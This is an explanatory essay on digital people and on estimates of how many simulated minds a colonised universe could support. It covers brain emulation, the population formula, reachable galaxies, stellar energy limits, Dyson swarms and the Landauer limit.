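# Digital people and how many simulated minds a colonised universe could hold

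## What a digital person is and how such populations are estimated

A digital person is a morally relevant person whose mind runs on a computer instead of in a biological brain. Nobody knows how to make one. The idea is still important in writing about the far future, because a computer can run wherever there is energy, raw material and a way to shed heat. A civilisation that spread to other stars would find enormous supplies of all three, so it could in principle hold far more people than biology allows. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, puts the number of humans born so far at around 100 billion. Published totals for digital lives run as high as 10^58. Totals of that size come from multiplying a few quantities together, and judging one requires knowing what those quantities are.

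The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), he asked readers to imagine a computer simulation of a specific person in a virtual environment, one that reacts to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox just as that person would. *Digital People FAQ*, a companion piece on his blog, Cold Takes, uses a broader definition that covers any digital entity that has moral value and human rights and can deal with its surroundings at least as skilfully as people today. Such an entity need not copy any human brain. Karnofsky also allows that an entity could have moral value without these skills, or the reverse, so a future might hold very capable AIs that do not matter morally alongside digital beings that matter a great deal but can do little. For counting lives, moral value is the relevant property,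 and skill matters only because somebody has to build the computers.

### Emulation and imitation

The easiest kind of digital person to picture is a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic procedure as scanning the brain's structure in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. They hypothesise that knowing all the relevant parts of the brain, and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, is enough to do this without understanding how a brain produces thought.

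Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also goes through the same internal steps. Suppose the original has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and that its output is g(x(t)). A model with its own state X and rule F simulates the original if, from nearly the same start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. No model of a brain is likely to meet this definition exactly, since brains are plausibly chaotic and tiny differences at the start would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest that the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

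The distinction explains why a chatbot that imitates somebody is not that person in digital form. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, take the case of a language model trained on a diary. It picks up the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary contains far less information than it would take to pin down the brain that wrote it. Ask about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, and the model will most likely make up something plausible, where an emulation would draw on the memory trace itself or report that there is none. (Whether a chatbot might matter morally in its own right is a different question. Either way it would not be the writer.)

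Karnofsky starts with a cruder example, the American football player Jerry Rice as he appears in the video game Madden NFL 98. The figure on the screen runs, catches and responds to tackles roughly as Rice would, but has no inner life. Karnofsky then imagines designers improving the game until the simulated Rice files his taxes and jokes with his children exactly as the real one does, and concludes that this figure would have a mind that works just like Rice's. That conclusion is a bit hasty, because on Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, matching behaviour is enough only for a simulation. It follows only if the designers got the match by reproducing what goes on in Rice's head, or if there is no other way to get a match that good, which may well be true.

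A digital person can exist as pure software, whereas a human in virtual reality still has a biological body. The heroes of the film *The Matrix*, for example, see and touch a computed world but have biological bodies elsewhere. This makes a large difference to a population estimate, because those bodies need food, air and somewhere to live.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete wiring maps, at the level of single connections between neurons, exist only for small organisms such as the fruit fly. The largest volume of human brain mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked 104 neurons in it, out of some 16,000 cells. No one has settled which biological details a faithful emulation needs. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. The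 Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model rests on a 2024 paper and that the company had not released the new part, which links the model to the body. The population totals assume that someone will eventually emulate a human brain or find another way to make a digital person.

"Digital mind" is a looser term. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses it for AI systems with enough of certain outward traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn and to navigate an environment. Virtual friends and computer-game characters can qualify. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s, and he leaves open whether they have any experiences. His number is a forecast about products, so it isn't comparable to 10^58.

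### What copying, speed and back-ups would change

Digital people would be strange mostly because they would be software. Anyone with the file could copy a digital person as exactly as any other program. Karnofsky expects this to cause explosive economic growth, since digital people could design and make more computers, which would run more digital people. They could also run faster than biological humans, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster, or slower to save money. He imagines temporary copies that finish a job and then retire to a pleasant virtual life at a slow, cheap speed. He also imagines people who copy themselves hundreds of times to learn a skill, then keep the most successful version and copy it many times.

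Back-ups would let digital people avoid death, but Karnofsky considers this minor next to the other effects. He is more disturbed that whoever controls a virtual environment could keep a regime in place for a very long time by resetting a whole community to an earlier state whenever, for example, power was about to change hands. He thinks a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that its early years could irreversibly determine which it becomes.

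Because digital people could be copied, their population could grow as fast as the hardware running them, without waiting for children to grow up. Digital people who don't age have no natural lifespan, so estimates have to define "a life" as a unit of measurement. Newberry counts in human-life-equivalents, each equal to the amount of life in one human lifetime (in practice, a century), and explicitly assumes that this unit keeps its moral meaning over cosmological timescales.

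### The formula

The estimates use powers of ten, where 10^3 is 1,000, 10^6 is a million, and adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten. Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents, and dividing means subtracting them. Sizes are easy to misjudge in this notation because 10^58 looks only somewhat bigger than 10^45 but is ten trillion times bigger.

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the Sun gives out nearly 4 × 10^26 watts.

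An operation is one basic step of computation. Depending on the author, it can mean an arithmetic step such as adding two numbers, a single logic step, or the erasure of one bit. In 2021 Karnofsky estimated that a computer costing about $10,000 could perform 10^14 arithmetic steps per second. If such a machine drew 1,000 watts (a round figure for illustration), it would perform 10^11 of these steps per joule.

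With these units, the estimate is:

lives = stars × power per star × operations per joule × time ÷ operations per life

The number of stars times the power per star gives the civilisation's total power supply in watts. Multiplying that by operations per joule gives operations per second, and multiplying again by time in seconds gives the total number of operations the civilisation ever performs. Dividing this total by the number of operations in one life gives the number of lives. The operations in one life are the operations per second that a mind needs times the number of seconds in a life. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds.

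To illustrate the calculation with absurdly small numbers, suppose a civilisation has 5 stars that give 200 watts each, or 1,000 watts in all. Its computers do 1,000 operations per joule, so they do a million operations per second. The stars shine for 10,000 seconds, which allows 10^10 operations. A mind needs 100 operations per second and a life lasts 50 seconds, so one life takes 5,000 operations. The civilisation could therefore simulate 10^10 ÷ 5,000, or two million, lives.

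Running everyone ten times faster would not change that answer, as long as each operation still used the same energy. Each life would last 5 seconds of clock time but still take 5,000 operations. An error in any one factor would change the answer, and errors in several factors multiply. If errors in four factors each inflate the total tenfold, the result is ten thousand times too large.

Some authors simplify the formula. Newberry, for example, divides the available power by the 20 watts a human brain uses. This replaces two terms with the single assumption that computers would turn energy into conscious life about as efficiently as brains do.

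As Shiller notes, counting operations avoids having to decide where one digital individual stops and the next begins, which is hard when anyone can clone a program or split it into diverging versions. But it requires estimating what a given number of operations amounts to and how much of the hardware is in use.

### Four quantities that look alike

The carrying capacity is the number of minds that can be alive at one time. In the toy case, a million operations per second supports 10,000 minds that each need 100 operations per second. Newberry estimates that the Milky Way's carrying capacity is 10^34 digital people. He states this as lives per century, which equals the number alive at one time only because he assumes that a life lasts a century.

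The formula directly gives the number of lives over all time. In the toy case this is two million, from 10,000 minds at a time over 200 successive lifetimes. Newberry's estimate of 10^45 for the Milky Way is also a total over all time. Unlike the carrying capacity, such a total depends on how long the civilisation lasts.

Lives forgone per unit of delay is a rate. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so a civilisation that starts late loses the computation it could have run in the meantime. In the toy case, each second of delay wastes a million operations, or 200 lives. The much-quoted figure of 10^38 lives is the loss for each century of delay in settling one supercluster of galaxies, so it can't be compared directly with a total for all time.

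The expected number of lives is the sum, over possible futures, of each future's probability times the number of lives in it. If the toy civilisation has a one in a hundred chance of ever using its five stars, and otherwise stays at home and has 1,000 lives, the expected number is 0.01 × 2,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 20,990. Neither future contains 20,990 lives, and nearly all of that number comes from the unlikely one. Newberry complains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 total of 10^58 is about how many people *could* exist. Newberry's own estimate of how many to expect is around 10^30. The two are estimating different quantities, so the gap between their numbers is not in itself a disagreement.

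### Why anyone makes these estimates

People mostly use these numbers as a premise in other arguments. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future, and the argument depends on that future being large. They use three values for the expected number of future beings, with 10^24 as their main estimate, 10^18 as a low one, and 10^14 for a future confined to Earth and without digital minds. They estimate that $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids would add on average 300,000 future lives on the main estimate, 0.3 on the low one and 0.00003 on the Earthbound one, while $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives now. The asteroid search therefore does more good than bednets on the first two estimates but less on the third. They think that work on the risks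 of advanced AI does more good than bednets even on the smallest estimate. Others argue directly from the largest totals. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *digital minds are most of what matters*, cites 10^58 and infers that roughly all expected future minds are digital, even for someone who is fairly sure that digital minds are impossible. The post warns against taking the number too literally, and Karnofsky calls such totals "extremely speculative".

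### Physics, engineering and morals

The factors in the formula rest on different kinds of evidence. Astronomers know well enough for this purpose how many stars there are, how much power they give out and how long they will shine. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. How close real machines could come to that minimum, how much of a star's light they could catch and how many stars anyone could reach are engineering guesses about equipment that nobody has built. The number of operations a mind needs is also a guess, and a better estimate depends on progress in neuroscience. How long a civilisation would last, and whether it would use its stars to run digital people at all, are forecasts about what people or their successors will do.

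Counting simulated minds as "lives" requires the moral judgements that a program of the right kind is a person and that a century of its existence counts for as much as a century of anyone else's. Claiming that more such lives would add value requires the further judgement that a world is better for having more of them.

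## How many stars could be reached and how much energy they hold

The Solar System has one star, and Newberry puts the Milky Way at 100 to 400 billion. Nick Bostrom's 2003 estimate used 10^13 stars for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way. The largest region that anyone could settle is the affectable universe, which is the part that something leaving Earth now could ever reach at up to the speed of light. Ord (2021) proposed the name in *The Edges of Our Universe* and estimates that the region holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The choice of region alone can therefore change a population estimate by a factor of more than 10^20.

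Bostrom's figure seems low, since the Virgo cluster, just one part of the supercluster, has around 1,000 galaxies by Ord's count. The top of Ord's range seems high. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate in *Eternity in six hours* that the visible universe has about 5 × 10^22 stars, and Ord says that we could ever affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can see. That would leave at most 2.5 × 10^21 stars, so the bottom of his range is safer to use.

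### Why expansion sets a final boundary

Distant galaxies are moving apart because the space between them is expanding. Gravity binds the Milky Way to the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, but everything beyond the group is receding. In the standard cosmological model, constant dark energy makes the expansion accelerate.

It's easiest to see why this limits travel on a map that fixes every group of galaxies at its present distance. (Cosmologists call distances on this map comoving.) Expansion doesn't move the galaxies on the map, but it slows down anyone crossing it, because each light year on the map corresponds to more and more real space. If a(t) is the size of space at time t relative to today, light crosses 1/a(t) light years of map per year. Its eventual reach is

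r = ∫ c dt / a(t), taken from now to the infinite future.

In the long run, Ord expects lengths to double every 12 billion years. If they did so starting today, light would cross 8.7 billion light years, measured at today's scale, in the first 12 billion years, and half as much in each 12 billion years as in the one before. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years. Space is currently expanding somewhat faster than this, and Ord's full calculation gives a radius of 16.5 billion light years. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives figures for how far light can travel in total and how much of that distance it has already covered, which imply a similar radius of 16.7 billion light years.

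The observable universe is much bigger than the reachable region, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years, because we see distant galaxies by light that left them long ago. An estimate that counts all its galaxies as reachable is more than 20 times too high.

The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies and waiting a billion about 20%, so the departure date hardly affects an estimate unless the delay is enormous. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain reachable. The Virgo Supercluster is not held together by gravity, so its groups and clusters will eventually lose contact with each other.

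All of this assumes that dark energy is constant, which means that w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, equals −1. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. Any value between −1 and −1/3 would still leave a finite number of reachable galaxies. Above −1/3 the number would have no limit, and below −1 the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

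### How the reach depends on speed

A spacecraft that travels at a constant fraction f of the speed of light can reach f times as far as light can. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the spacecraft can reach f³ times as many galaxies. At 10% of light speed, it can reach a thousandth of the galaxies that light can. A craft slower than about 0.2% of light speed might not escape the Milky Way.

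Newberry treats every number of reachable galaxies from the Local Group's few dozen up to 20 billion as equally likely, which should give an average of about 10 billion. If all speeds up to that of light are equally likely instead, the average of f³ is a quarter, and the expected number falls to 5 billion.

Expansion gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes, so the craft needs further thrust to keep a constant speed. Ord's rule applies to craft that thrust continuously or make many stops and accelerate again after each. Armstrong and Sandberg considered probes that fly straight to their target galaxy after a single launch. They calculated the probes' paths through expanding space and multiplied the reachable volume by the average density of bright galaxies. The table compares their results, with distances converted from parsecs, to what Ord's rule gives for his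 20 billion galaxies.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Reach if coasting, billion light years | Galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg | Reach at constant speed, billion light years | Galaxies, from Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 8.3 | 2.5 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 13.2 | 10 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 16.3 | 19 billion |

At half the speed of light, coasting halves the distance reached, which cuts the volume to about an eighth. Ord also assumes about twice as many galaxies per unit volume. These two differences explain nearly all of the twentyfold gap in the first row.

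Bostrom's 2014 figures are close to those for coasting probes. Pablo, an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives them as 10^18 stars for probes at half the speed of light and 10^20 for probes at 99%. Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts come to about 6 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^20 stars at the same speeds, assuming 50 billion stars per galaxy. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives 4 × 10^20 stars.

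### Whether anyone could make the trip

Armstrong and Sandberg look for machines that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build, a method they call exploratory engineering. They assume people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. Their probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and build other things from local materials. They chose this weight partly by comparison with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can still grow into oaks. On reaching a galaxy, the probe would land on an asteroid or planet, build more probes, and send them to the galaxy's other stars.

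A fixed launcher near the Sun would accelerate the probes, but each would have to carry its own fuel for stopping. For a 30-gram payload, "Eternity in Six Hours" estimates a launch mass of 35 tonnes for a fission rocket braking from 50% of light speed, 15 tonnes for a fusion rocket braking from 80%, and 5 kilograms for an antimatter rocket braking from 99%. Braking from 99% by fission would require a launch mass of 3 × 10^27 kilograms, more than the mass of Jupiter. Because dust would destroy some of the fastest probes, the paper's plan sends 40 of them to each galaxy, but only two if the slower probes are used.

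The fusion version needs the most energy, about 1.4 × 10^30 joules for all 762 million galaxies. Collectors around the Sun could supply this in six hours, even if they captured only a third of its output and the launcher wasted half of that. With a 500-tonne payload, based on a probe designed in 1980, collecting the energy would take 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

There is enough energy for the journey, but the payload may not survive it. A probe bound for the farthest galaxies would have to work after coasting for billions of years. Travelling in stages would shorten each flight to roughly millions of years, but every stop would have to become a working settlement that sends out more ships.

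Ord points out that the journey would be particularly hard for biological humans. Data would travel far more easily. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond, storing one bit per atom, could hold all the world's data plus a file of the brain connections of everyone in Britain. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) uses the same idea to argue that if intergalactic travel is practical, then either technological civilisations are rare, with at most about one per hundred galaxies like ours, or nobody can reconstruct intelligent beings from digital data. Otherwise some civilisation would already have settled every galaxy it could reach, including ours, to stop others from doing so first. The second possibility would undermine the population totals, which depend on running minds from data.

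### How other civilisations would shrink the share

Armstrong and Sandberg also reversed their calculation to estimate how many galaxies could have sent probes to us. Probes that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. None seems to have arrived, so there may be nobody out there, or the probes may still be on the way.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that "grabby" civilisations are on the way. In its model, these civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. The model assumes that evolution had to get through several hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all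 within time T grows as T^n. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should arise in the distant future. Humans therefore look strangely early, since Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of civilisations would appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

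Their explanation is that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so a civilisation like ours has to appear before they do or not at all. The model needs three numbers:

- **The number of hard steps.** In the rare cases where evolution finishes in time, the steps come at equal average intervals, and the habitable time left at the end has the same average length. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of a window of roughly 5.4 billion, which suggests 3.9 steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6, with 3 to 12 as plausible.
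- **The rate at which grabby civilisations arise.** They estimate this by treating today as a typical date for one to begin.
- **The speed of expansion.** They infer that this is high, because we see no occupied regions in the sky. A slow civilisation's light would run far ahead of it, whereas a fast one arrives soon after its light. Even at half the speed of light, Ord notes, a civilisation would already be halfway here when we first saw it.

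On this model, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. If ours became one, it would meet another in 200 million to 2 billion years, and each would end up with between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies. That is about 700 to 200,000 times fewer than Ord's 20 billion.

It matters a lot whether planets around small, long-lived stars can produce civilisations. If flares or atmospheric loss make these planets uninhabitable, humans may not be early and there is less to explain. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes advanced life can only arise much as it did on Earth, and that ocean worlds would avoid most of these problems. The reply is fair, but nobody has shown that ocean worlds produce civilisations either.

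The estimate of speed also assumes that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand while leaving few visible signs, in which case we can infer less from an empty-looking sky. Ord suggests that a patient civilisation might delay its visible activity in each galaxy until light from it could no longer warn anyone outside the civilisation's eventual territory.

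Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, reach a different conclusion about speed. They use the Self-Indication Assumption, a controversial rule on which we should reason as if we had been picked at random from all possible observers. The rule favours theories on which more observers find themselves in our situation. In their model γ is the rate at which civilisations like ours appear, q is the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand, and v is its speed as a fraction of light speed. The number of civilisations that find themselves in empty space today, as we do, is proportional to

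γ × exp(−γ q v³ s),

where s is a constant that depends on how much space and time earlier civilisations had to arise in. The exponential is the share of space that is still empty. Since γ is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude, Olson and Ord treat each order of magnitude as equally likely, which means weighting each value by 1/γ. Adding up over all values of γ then leaves 1/(q v³ s). So whatever one believed about speed before, the rule divides the probability of each v by v³, and that of each q by q.

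For example, suppose the maximum speed had seemed equally likely to be 10% or 90% of light speed. After the update, the slower speed is about 730 times as likely as the faster one, and the expected number of reachable galaxies, ignoring any neighbours, drops from 7.3 billion to about 40 million.

Finding no expanding civilisations in a survey of the sky would move the estimate of v part of the way back up, since fast ones are harder to see before they arrive. Learning to expand would do the same for q. The adjustment changes nothing for someone already certain that expansion is negligibly slow or almost never happens. Anyone who rejects the Self-Indication Assumption can ignore the adjustment entirely, so it is a much less secure reason for a small estimate than the speed of light or dark energy.

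### Power and lifetime

The stars that will shine for trillions of years are very dim, so multiplying the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts by the number of stars and by trillions of years would overestimate the energy they release.

Hanson and colleagues use the rough rule that a star's lifetime is proportional to 1/m³, where m is its mass. If the fuel a star burns is proportional to its mass, its power must be proportional to m⁴. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass would last about a thousand times as long, or ten trillion years, but at a ten-thousandth of the Sun's power. Over its life it would give out a tenth as much energy as the Sun. By their approximation, only a few per cent of stars are as heavy as the Sun, so most stars are dimmer than the Sun.

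Ord gives a limit that avoids tracking each kind of star: less than 0.1% of the mass of stars will ever be radiated as starlight. For the Sun, that is under 2 × 10^44 joules. (The smallest stars may do better because they burn more of their hydrogen, but turning hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7% of its mass, so they can't do vastly better.)

Multiplying the Sun's output by ten trillion years gives more energy per star than this limit allows. The result is 1.2 × 10^47 joules. For a star of half the Sun's mass, which Ord gives as the average, that is over a thousand times the limit and more than the energy of the star's entire mass by E = mc². Newberry's Milky Way estimate has a similar problem, since he multiplies 1% of the Sun's output by the number of stars and by 2.5 trillion years, although he notes that not all stars are like the Sun.

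The table gives each region's present power and an upper limit on its total starlight. The power figures for the Milky Way and the affectable universe are Ord's. The supercluster's figure is scaled up from the Milky Way's, and the upper limits follow from Ord's limits on starlight.

| Region | Stars | Present power, watts | Most starlight ever, joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar System | 1 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^44 |
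| Milky Way | 1–4 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^37 | 1–4 × 10^55 |
| Virgo Supercluster (Bostrom's count) | 10^13 | 1–4 × 10^39 | 10^57 |
| Affectable universe | about 10^21 | 4 × 10^46 | 10^65 |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the longest time that today's power could continue. This is about 80 billion years for the affectable universe and 8 to 32 billion for the Milky Way. An estimate that covers trillions of years must therefore use a much lower power than today's.

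Scaling up from our own galaxy can also give too high a total. Ord's figure for the affectable universe averages 2 × 10^36 watts per galaxy, a twentieth of the Milky Way's output. Newberry assumes for simplicity that every galaxy could support as many people as ours, so on these figures he overstates the available power by a factor of about 20.

Even this ceiling is too high once travel time is counted. A civilisation travelling at a constant speed close to that of light would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within range and 60 billion to reach 90%. Every Sun-like star now shining will have burnt out by then, though red dwarfs and newly formed stars will remain.

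### Energy beyond starlight

Stars release only a small fraction of the energy in their mass, so a civilisation might get more by using the matter some other way. Ord's main example is dropping it into black holes. As matter spirals in, it forms a hot disc that gives off 5.7% of its mass as light, more than 50 times the limit for starlight. If a civilisation could build the equipment for this, the starlight lost before it arrived would make little difference, because burnt-out stars would still hold nearly all of their original mass.

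It is less clear how much other matter could be used. Dark matter and the gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter. Nobody currently knows how to do anything useful with dark matter, and the gas may be too thinly spread to collect.

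## How a Dyson swarm would turn starlight into computation

A star sends nearly all its light into empty space. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilisation might eventually surround its star with an "artificial biosphere" to catch this light. The energy would have to leave as heat, so he proposed that astronomers look for stars that glow unusually brightly in the infrared. Dyson was thinking of living space, but the same collectors could power computers.

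A Dyson swarm is a very large number of independent collectors that orbit a star and together capture most of its light. People usually call such a structure a Dyson sphere, which suggests a solid shell, but Dyson soon explained that he had meant a loose collection of objects on separate orbits. A solid shell wouldn't stay in place, because a star and a uniform hollow shell around it exert no net gravitational pull on each other. After the slightest nudge, the shell would drift until it hit the star.

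A swarm has a different problem, which is that its satellites can collide. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a report on an MIT meeting about giant artificial intelligences that run on captured energy, cites calculations by the astronomer Brian Lacki. In these calculations, debris from each collision causes more collisions, and an uncontrolled swarm can start to break up within a few orbits, or a few years at Earth's distance from the Sun. Small satellites could steer without fuel using the pressure of sunlight and of the heat they radiate. But a swarm that houses people for billions of years would need active traffic control throughout, which population estimates generally assume without mentioning.

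Satellites on random orbits also shade one another. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), the astronomer Jason Wright approximates the share of starlight a swarm catches as 1 − e^(−τ), where τ is the collectors' total area divided by the area of a sphere at their distance. Enough collectors to cover the sphere once would catch 63% of the light, and twice as many would catch 86%.

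### Finding the material

Wright calculates that a layer 1 centimetre thick around the Sun, at Earth's distance, would take roughly the mass of the Earth. Dyson had considered using Jupiter, which could supply a layer two or three metres thick at twice that distance. He estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would use as much energy as the Sun gives out in 800 years.

Mercury would be much easier. Pulling it apart against its own gravity would take about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, treating it as a uniform sphere. The Sun gives out that much energy in 80 minutes. Mercury's material would make a layer around the Sun about half a millimetre thick at Earth's distance, or nearly 4 millimetres at Mercury's own. Armstrong and Sandberg, who need a swarm to launch their proposed intergalactic probes, suggested starting with a small solar-powered mine on Mercury and using each batch of collectors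 to power the mining of a larger one. On their assumptions, this would use up the planet in about three decades. Nobody has machines that can mine, refine and build with almost no human help, as the plan requires.

A dying star could also supply the material. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a working paper in which the astronomers Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues imagine computing with the carbon-rich dust that blows off certain old stars, which would avoid the need to take a planet apart. The drawback, a reader of the article commented, is that a civilisation around a younger star would have to stop growing until the star reached that stage.

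Humanity has put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit. Wright estimates that they block about 10^-19 of the sunlight that would otherwise have escaped into space. Covering a whole sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance would take 61 doublings of that area, or more than 120 years at one doubling every two years.

Computing in orbit began on a tiny scale. In May 2025 China launched the first 12 satellites of a planned computing constellation, and that November the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 processor. SpaceX applied in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. If each had 1,000 square metres of panels, together they would block about 4 × 10^-15 of the Sun's light.

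### How many bits a star could erase

The usual starting point for a swarm's computing power is the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit. Rolf Landauer derived it at IBM in 1961. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. Physics doesn't allow that loss of disorder to happen for free, so an equal or greater amount of disorder has to appear somewhere else, normally as heat. The minimum heat is

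E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). At 300 K, a warm summer's day, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule can therefore erase up to 3.5 × 10^20 bits, the same efficiency that Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives in smaller units of energy. Multiplying by the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts gives 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second.

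The limit falls with temperature, so colder computers could do more. Space is at 2.7 K because of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. At 2.7 K, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10^49 erasures per second, and some estimates use that figure. But a swarm has to be warmer than its surroundings to radiate away all the power it absorbs. A surface at temperature T radiates only σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a fixed constant, so halving the temperature means using sixteen times the area to radiate the same power.

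Wright works this out by tracking entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Each erasure creates k ln 2 of entropy, which has to leave with the outgoing heat. Heat radiation at temperature T carries 4/(3T) of entropy per joule. (The more familiar 1/T is for heat passing between bodies at fixed temperatures. Radiation exerts pressure, which accounts for the extra third.) Sunlight brings in some entropy of its own, though not much, since the Sun's surface is so hot. The entropy that erasures can add is the difference between what leaves and what arrives, so the number of erasures per second is

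r = (4/3) × L/(k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T\*),

where L is the star's power, T is the temperature of the swarm and T\* is that of the star's surface, about 5,800 K for the Sun. At 300 K this gives 1.7 × 10^47, slightly more than the simple calculation.

A complete shell's distance from its star determines its temperature: T = T\* × √(R\*/R), where T\* and R\* are the star's temperature and radius, and R is the shell's radius. The table applies Wright's formulas to the Sun.

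| Distance from the Sun (Earth's = 1) | Temperature, K | Area (shell at Earth's distance = 1) | Erasures per second | Erasures per unit of area (at Earth's distance = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,250 | 0.01 | 3.4 × 10^46 | 27 |
| 1 | 394 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1 |
| 10 | 125 | 100 | 4.2 × 10^47 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 39 | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^48 | 0.001 |
| 9,700 | 4 | 94 million | 1.3 × 10^49 | 0.000001 |

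The temperature in the last row is close to that of space. A shell that cold would have a radius of 0.15 light years, and an Earth's mass of material spread over it would be about one atom thick. That layer would have to include the collectors, computers and radiators. A figure of 10^49 for the Sun is therefore within the Landauer limit, but no one could plausibly build the shell it requires.

The table also shows why Wright concludes that small, hot swarms make the best use of material. For large shells, the rate grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the rate takes sixteen times the mass. Moving material inwards gains far more from the stronger light than it loses to the extra heat. For a single satellite, the best distance under his formula is 1.8 times the Sun's radius, where the equipment would reach 4,300 K and melt. In practice, the melting point limits how close the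 first collectors can go, and Curtis and colleagues put the maximum temperature somewhere between 1,000 and 3,000 K.

A civilisation with plenty of matter and no other stars within reach might still build a cold swarm, because it would care more about total computation than computation per tonne. The choice of distance isn't very important for a population estimate, since moving the swarm from a tenth of Earth's distance to ten times Earth's distance increases its area ten-thousandfold but its computing rate only twelvefold. Imperfect engines don't change the estimate much either. In one standard model of a practical heat engine, which allows for the time heat takes to flow, a shell at Earth's distance loses only a fifth of its erasures. The figure of 10^47 erasures per second is therefore fairly solid for machines that reach the Landauer limit, but it is much less certain that machines can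 come anywhere near that limit.

### Matrioshka brains

Robert Bradbury, a programmer who wrote about the far future, proposed a more elaborate design called a Matrioshka brain, a computer made of nested shells around a star and named after Russian nesting dolls. In the mailing-list message *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury (1999) explained that each layer would send its waste heat only outwards, where it would power the next layer. Each layer would be larger and cooler than the one inside it, and the outermost would radiate at close to the temperature of space.

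Wright shows that nesting shells yields no extra computation at the Landauer limit. Suppose an inner shell runs at 1,000 K and an outer one at 300 K. His formula gives 4.4 × 10^46 erasures per second for the inner shell and 1.24 × 10^47 for the outer one, or 1.7 × 10^47 in all. A single shell at 300 K performs the same total, because the inner shell only does erasing that the outer shell could have done. The inner shell's contribution is proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T\* and the outer one's to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁, where T₁ and T₂ are the shells' temperatures and T\* is the star's, so T₁ cancels from the sum. With imperfect engines, the extra shell reduces the total.

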